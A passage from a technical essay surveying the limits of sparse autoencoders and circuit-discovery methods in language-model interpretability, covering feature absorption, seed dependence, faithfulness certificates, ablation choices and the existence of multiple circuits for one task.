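An autoencoder can also reduce L0 without increasing its error. Suppose, using "country" and "in North America" again, that the autoencoder can activate any number of latents, with a small penalty for each. With the correct dictionary, the word "Canada" activates both latents. But the autoencoder could instead have a latent for "North American country", whose direction is the sum of the two, and leave the "country" latent inactive on "Canada". The reconstruction is still perfect, and "Canada" now needs one latent instead of two.

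Researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general one. It tends to happen when one feature occurs only together with another. A researcher who saw the "country" latent activate on France, Japan and Kenya would label it "country". That label would wrongly predict that the latent activates on Canada and Mexico, and ablating the latent would not remove the model's representation of Canada as a country. Splitting texts into French law, other French and other legal reduced the earlier dictionary's L0 in much the same way.

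A penalty on active latents also discourages latents for features that are active on most inputs. A latent that is active on 90% of tokens adds 0.9 to the average L0, as much as 90 latents that are each active on 1%. But a network may well have features that matter on nearly every input, like size and furriness in the imaginary network that draws animals. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that if such a feature is correlated with many others, the latents for those other features can each pick up a bit of it.

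Some trained dictionaries contain dense latents, such as the ones that probably stored an average in the image classifiers of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues. A dense latent can be a real feature or a by-product of the method, and how often it activates isn't enough alone to tell which.

### Different seeds and untrained networks

If autoencoders found a network's features, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same ones. But Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that two autoencoders can perform alike and still contain different features.

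Two dictionaries could find different features and both be right if the network has more features than either can hold, such as a million features when each dictionary has room for 70,000. But this would not explain the failures on artificial data, where the dictionary was as large as the set of features. Even if this explanation is right, a researcher who finds no latent for deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the network has no such feature.

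Another check is to train an autoencoder on a network whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different activations. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that autoencoders produce interpretable latents there too. A latent that responds to words about time may therefore reflect a pattern in the text rather than something the network learned. Latents from trained networks need not be spurious, since those networks presumably do represent time, but the fact that a latent is interpretable is only weak evidence that the network learned what it represents.

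### Uses that don't need the true features

Defenders can reply that a dictionary may be useful even if its latents aren't the features the network uses. Someone who wants to detect messages about weapons needs the latents to preserve the relevant information, but doesn't need a single latent that means "weapons".

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) develops this idea by changing the training objective so that simple linear classifiers, retrained on the reconstruction, can recover what similar classifiers could recover from the original activations. Its guarantee explicitly excludes the network's own later layers, which were trained on the original activations and may be unable to use the reconstruction. The method also doesn't guarantee that a concept will be concentrated in a few latents. It therefore supports using sparse autoencoders as a form of compression, but not explaining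 an output by naming a few latents.

Korznikov and colleagues discuss a related reply, that latents are meaningful in groups rather than individually. They object that researchers label, steer and ablate single latents. They also tested probing with the best five latents together. The trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by only 3 to 8%, but they did so in every model and layer tested.

Better tests might show larger differences. Chanin found that two standard tests, which ablate latents related to a concept, can give an autoencoder worse scores the longer it trains. He recommends abandoning them. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five. When the probe used one latent, a difference of only 0.004 between scores was enough to be reliable.

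Few tests could tell similar autoencoders apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On the ordinary one-latent probing test, a different variant scored best in each of the three repetitions. Much of the reported progress in autoencoder design is based on comparisons of this kind.

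### Certifying that predictions survive

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proposed a certificate for a different property. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual and measure how well it predicts text. From this they derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

loss of the model ≤ loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + Δ × miss rate + a margin for sampling

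The miss rate is how often a new text needs latents that never appeared in an earlier sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. For a late layer of Llama-3-8B, the terms add up to 6.21 + 0.92 + 16.97 × 0.0029 = 7.17 bits. With 10,000 texts, the margin adds 0.75 bits, which brings the limit to 7.92 bits.

One could bound the model's loss more tightly by testing the model directly. The detour through the autoencoder is useful because the limit is low only if the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. The original model's loss was 5.3 bits. These are the results for four of the 32 layers:

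| Layer | Loss with the reconstruction (bits) | Same top prediction as the original | Informative certificate possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | No |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | No |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | Yes |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | Yes |

For layers 4 to 16, no amount of data would produce an informative certificate. The standard is very lenient, since layer 20 passes even though the reconstruction changes the model's top prediction almost two thirds of the time. The early layers may look worse than they should, because the method keeps a fixed number of latents regardless of the rule the autoencoder used in training.

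The certificate concerns average performance on ordinary text, unlike the worst-case limits of Ladner and Althoff. It also doesn't cover what individual latents mean, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal place outside the scope of their work. To check that the latents' identities matter, they shuffled which latent received which strength while keeping the number of active latents the same, and the loss changed much more. But they point out that shuffling would have the same effect on a dictionary nobody could interpret.

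### Choosing latents by what they change

Even a good dictionary can give a bad explanation if researchers pick the wrong latents from it. They usually look for latents whose activation rises and falls with some behaviour, then ablate or strengthen those latents to control the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue that the association between a latent's activation and a behaviour doesn't generally identify the effect of intervening on that latent.

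Their example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which the model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this. Ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. (They chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.)

Ordinary prompts don't vary the activations in every direction. Suppose an output depends on two quantities, x and y, and y is 0 in every prompt the researcher collects. The formulas x, x + 5y and x − 5y then fit the data equally well. If strengthening a latent changes y, the researcher can't tell from the data whether the output will rise, fall or stay the same. Guo and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from activations and outputs can determine this without further assumptions about how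 the model responds.

A researcher who has the model's weights can do better by calculating the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each activation changes. The predicted effect of an intervention is

effect ≈ average over prompts of (change in the activations × gradient)

If ablating a latent moves the activations by −2 along its direction, and the output has a slope of −0.1 in that direction, the output should rise by about 0.2. This prediction is exact only for very small changes, so Guo and colleagues compared it with the results of real interventions in four pairs of models and autoencoders. For ablations that had any effect, the predicted sign was correct in 91 to 97% of cases. Predictions from the correlation between activation and output were correct in 17 to 35%. Latents selected by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than latents selected by correlation.

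This makes sparse autoencoders more useful for changing a model's behaviour. It doesn't mean the latents are the features the model uses, because almost any direction in the activations, even a random one, has some effect on the output. A gradient measures how much the output depends on a direction, but the network might compute with quite different directions.

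## Does a small circuit show what the whole model does?

Researchers can build a circuit from a model's own neurons and weights, so it doesn't have to depend on whether a dictionary has found the right features. But they still have to choose which parts belong to the circuit, and they usually do this with a search that favours small circuits. The search may therefore return a small circuit even if the model doesn't compute its answer with one.

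The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a task with a clear right answer, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark.
2. Pick a set of parts and ablate everything else.
3. Measure the loss on the task.
4. Shrink the set for as long as the loss stays below a target.

Gao and colleagues trained on-off switches that automate the last three steps. Their program also rescales the model's final scores to suit the pruned circuit, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled. For each model and task, the program runs the search 256 times to tune the settings, which improves the results dramatically. These methods make the circuits smaller, but they also give the search more ways to reach the target loss without reproducing what the model does.

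### How a search can manufacture a circuit

Suppose a model predicts either "he" or "she", and three of its parts affect the score of the right pronoun. Part A adds 4, part B subtracts 4 and part C adds 1. The model is right if the total is above 0, and ablating a part removes exactly its contribution.

| Parts left running | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| B and C | −3 |
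| A and C | 5 |

The search would return C alone, and this circuit passes both standard tests that Arora and colleagues used. C preserves the whole score by itself, and ablating it leaves a score of zero. But ablating only A makes the model choose the wrong pronoun. The circuit leaves out A and B because they happen to cancel on these prompts. If A added only 1 on another prompt, the model would score −2 and choose the wrong pronoun, while the circuit would still predict the correct one.

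A search can also find a circuit that behaves in ways the full model doesn't. Someone looking for a circuit that chooses the wrong pronoun could get one here by ablating A. Real models have far more circuits to choose from, since there are about 10²⁸ ways to pick ten nodes from 3,000.

Layer normalisation, which divides a model's activations by their overall size, can also make a small circuit seem to do more than it does in the full model. Suppose 100 neurons each push the activations towards "she" by 0.1, for a total of 10, and the rest of the activations have a size of 30 at right angles to that push. The overall size is √(10² + 30²) = 31.6, so the push after normalisation is 10/31.6 = 0.32. Suppose a pruned circuit keeps ten of these neurons, which push by 1 in total, and pruning also shrinks the rest of the activations to 3. The overall size falls to 3.16, so the push after normalisation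 is again 0.32. The ten neurons seem to produce the whole effect, although they supply only a tenth of the push in the full model.

### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication of the weight-sparse results, using models trained on simple stories instead of Python code. He pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing a full stop or a question mark to end a sentence.

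The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with the unpruned models and found several signs that the circuits misrepresented what those models do.

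Drori first tested pruning on a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a circuit's size is some evidence of whether it is genuine. But nobody knows in advance how many nodes a real task should take, and a researcher who found a 30-node circuit for a plausible task would probably accept it. Drori also pointed to earlier studies in which similar methods searched networks with random weights and found subnetworks that did well on vision tasks.

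Another circuit lacked an attention pattern that the full model had. When the full model chooses a pronoun, one of its attention heads attends mainly to the name. The circuit included none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head averaged over all the tokens equally. The circuit still chose the right pronoun because the only nodes it kept for carrying information were strongly active on names and nearly inactive on other tokens.

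Some nodes behaved differently after pruning. One was active on female names in the pruned model and on male names in the full one. Another separated questions from statements only in the pruned model. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the pruned model would therefore be wrong for the full model.

The last problem concerned new prompts. In the two-name task, the pronoun refers to the first person, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first person's gender or the one that doesn't match the second person's. These methods disagree only when both people have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second method alone.

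Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting values and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them assigned almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts. Runs that differed only in their starting values could therefore produce circuits that scored well on the original prompts but behaved in opposite ways on new ones.

Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed, but said his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. His choice to set ablated nodes to zero may have worsened the problem. He did this because it usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set ablated nodes to their average activation. He later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes. His results show that this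 kind of pruning can go badly wrong, but they don't measure how often it did in Gao and colleagues' study.

### How well the original checks hold up

Besides the circuit's low loss, Gao and colleagues found that ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. This shows that the full model needs at least part of the circuit. The circuit could still be missing parts, since the one-part circuit in the pronoun example passes the same test.

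Two other checks are more informative because they involve the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues checked what their nodes respond to across ordinary training text and found that some, but not all, have a single consistent meaning. They also used the bracket-counting circuit to predict errors that the full model then made. Many of Drori's two-name circuits would fail a similar test because they predict errors on same-gender prompts that the full model usually avoids.

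Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation, which freezes a node at its average, is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They argue that it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That seems right for a randomly chosen set of nodes, but a search tries many sets and keeps the ones that help, and the nonsense task suggests that it can find them.

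### Changing what replaces the missing parts

The simplest fix for the normalisation problem is to freeze the divisor at its value in the full model. In the example with 100 neurons, the ten-neuron circuit would then get 1/31.6 = 0.03 instead of 0.32, and the search would have to add neurons. Drori found that freezing made circuits much larger at a given loss. In his larger model, it also made them behave more like the full model on same-gender prompts. In a smaller model, to his surprise, it made them behave less like the full model, so freezing alone doesn't solve the problem.

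Another remedy is to change the value that replaces an ablated part. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, so that a circuit isn't penalised just because zero or the average was an unnatural value. But fitting the constants to the task gives the search even more freedom, so this method helps more with avoiding the rejection of good circuits than the acceptance of bad ones.

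Causal scrubbing, proposed in 2022, is stricter. Gao and colleagues describe two conditions:

- If the explanation treats two activations of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other must not affect performance.
- If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value the node takes on ordinary text must not affect performance either.

Suppose a node labeled irrelevant has a value of −3 on half of all texts and +3 on the rest. Mean ablation fixes it at 0, while causal scrubbing would set it to −3 in some tests and +3 in others. If the right answer leads by only 2 points, one of those values could put a wrong answer ahead.

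But few circuits pass this test. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the condition on irrelevant nodes much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Their circuits met the other condition on only some tasks. One reason is that the strength of an activation can carry information. In the bracket circuit, for example, a node takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues believe full confidence in a circuit will require some version of causal scrubbing.

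Activation patching, a more lenient option, replaces a node's activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt. It can miss part of the computation. In the coding task about sets and strings, both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching doesn't change the nodes that copy the name, and the search leaves them out. Gao and colleagues got good scores more easily with patching but found the circuits unsatisfying.

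Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on details of the ablation method, and newer work shows that the effect can be large. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests under soft patching. Under hard ablation, which cut the circuit off from the surrounding computation, its output leaned towards complying instead. A faithfulness score with a minimum of zero would not have shown this reversal.

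The ablation also affects which circuit a search finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran one search method on GPT-2 with the same threshold and two kinds of ablation. The average circuit had 353 connections when the method patched in activations from other prompts, and 2,195 when it used zeros. Drori had found smaller circuits with zeros, but his method trained all the switches together, while this one removed connections one at a time.

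### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

All these methods test a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once, which is why the cancelling parts go unnoticed in the pronoun example. Ablating random subsets of the outside parts would sometimes remove A and keep B, and the score would then fall to −3.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a method for splitting up a model's weights. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, and training pushes these estimates down. The model's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is wholly or partly removed. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations that an adversary picks to change the output the most. Under this rule A and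 B both count as necessary, because removing only one of them changes the output, even though removing both does not.

The rule also excludes a trivial explanation in which every training text has its own invented piece that reproduces the model's output on that text alone. Each output would then need only one piece, but the pieces would be a list of memorised answers that explains nothing about how the model works. They would fail the test because they would interfere with each other if several ran at once.

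Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. That is a small fraction of the total, but still too many to read at a glance. Keeping only the pieces with any estimated importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training.

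The decomposition was only partly robust to the adversary, which searches step by step for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of these pieces completely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robustness is possible, but they don't think a decomposition should have to survive every attack.

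Their reason is that a strong enough adversary can exploit noise. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing a random half typically changes the score by about 0.16. An adversary who removes only the pieces that push it up can lower it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking whether the decomposition survives the ablations someone would realistically want to perform.

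### Many circuits for one task

Even if a circuit passes a strict test, it may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. Many circuits inside it made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

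Chen and colleagues also found two largely different circuits in GPT-2 that do the same task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found the second circuit by searching again with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and each was 100% accurate with every other connection set to zero. In 20 runs without the penalty, the circuits averaged 987 connections, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them.

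Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, but their own results cast some doubt on this. Ablating the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 93% of the second circuit's connections were still active. Either the 96 connections the circuits share were essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. In the second case, it isn't an independent mechanism in the full model.

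Some evidence suggests that different circuits for the same task share a core. Chen and colleagues found three connections that were 86.7% accurate on their own. In the full model, ablating any one of them had almost no effect, but ablating any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Removing one connection at a time would therefore not have revealed their importance. When the researchers excluded all three, their search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It still found good circuits for each of the task's two word orders separately, so the three connections aren't necessary in every case.

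The scoring also made it easy for different circuits to succeed, because a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. With another search method and a similar score, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections. That overlap rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from scoring that is too lenient.

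Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpreted such variety differently. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in the prompt, using five models and words ranging from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, as if the model handled them separately. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared for most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

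Bayat Makou and colleagues infer that the model does one computation, and that the search picks somewhat arbitrarily among redundant connections. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two. They recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections selected in most runs.

They also found that a common way of scoring circuits can hide these differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore seem small even though the test runs much more of the model.

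If several circuits can do a task, finding one is evidence that its parts are enough to do the task under the ablation used, but not that the rest of the model is irrelevant. Likewise, the refused loan applicant had two equally short sufficient reasons, and neither made the other irrelevant.

### Do attribution graphs avoid these problems?

Drori expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits, because researchers prune the graphs by estimated influence rather than searching directly for the lowest loss. He called for someone to check this, ideally by looking for prompts on which a graph predicts the wrong behaviour.

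Bushnaq and colleagues, who draw similar graphs between pieces of a model's weights, warn that gradient-based estimates of how much one node affects another can be wrong. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to the node that directs the head barely shifts its attention, so the gradient is close to zero, but removing that node could still have a large effect.

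Testing a graph's nodes by ablation is difficult too. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed transcoder features one at a time and found that most removals had no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy between features. When removing a single feature has no effect, the test can't show whether that feature is irrelevant or other features compensate for its loss.
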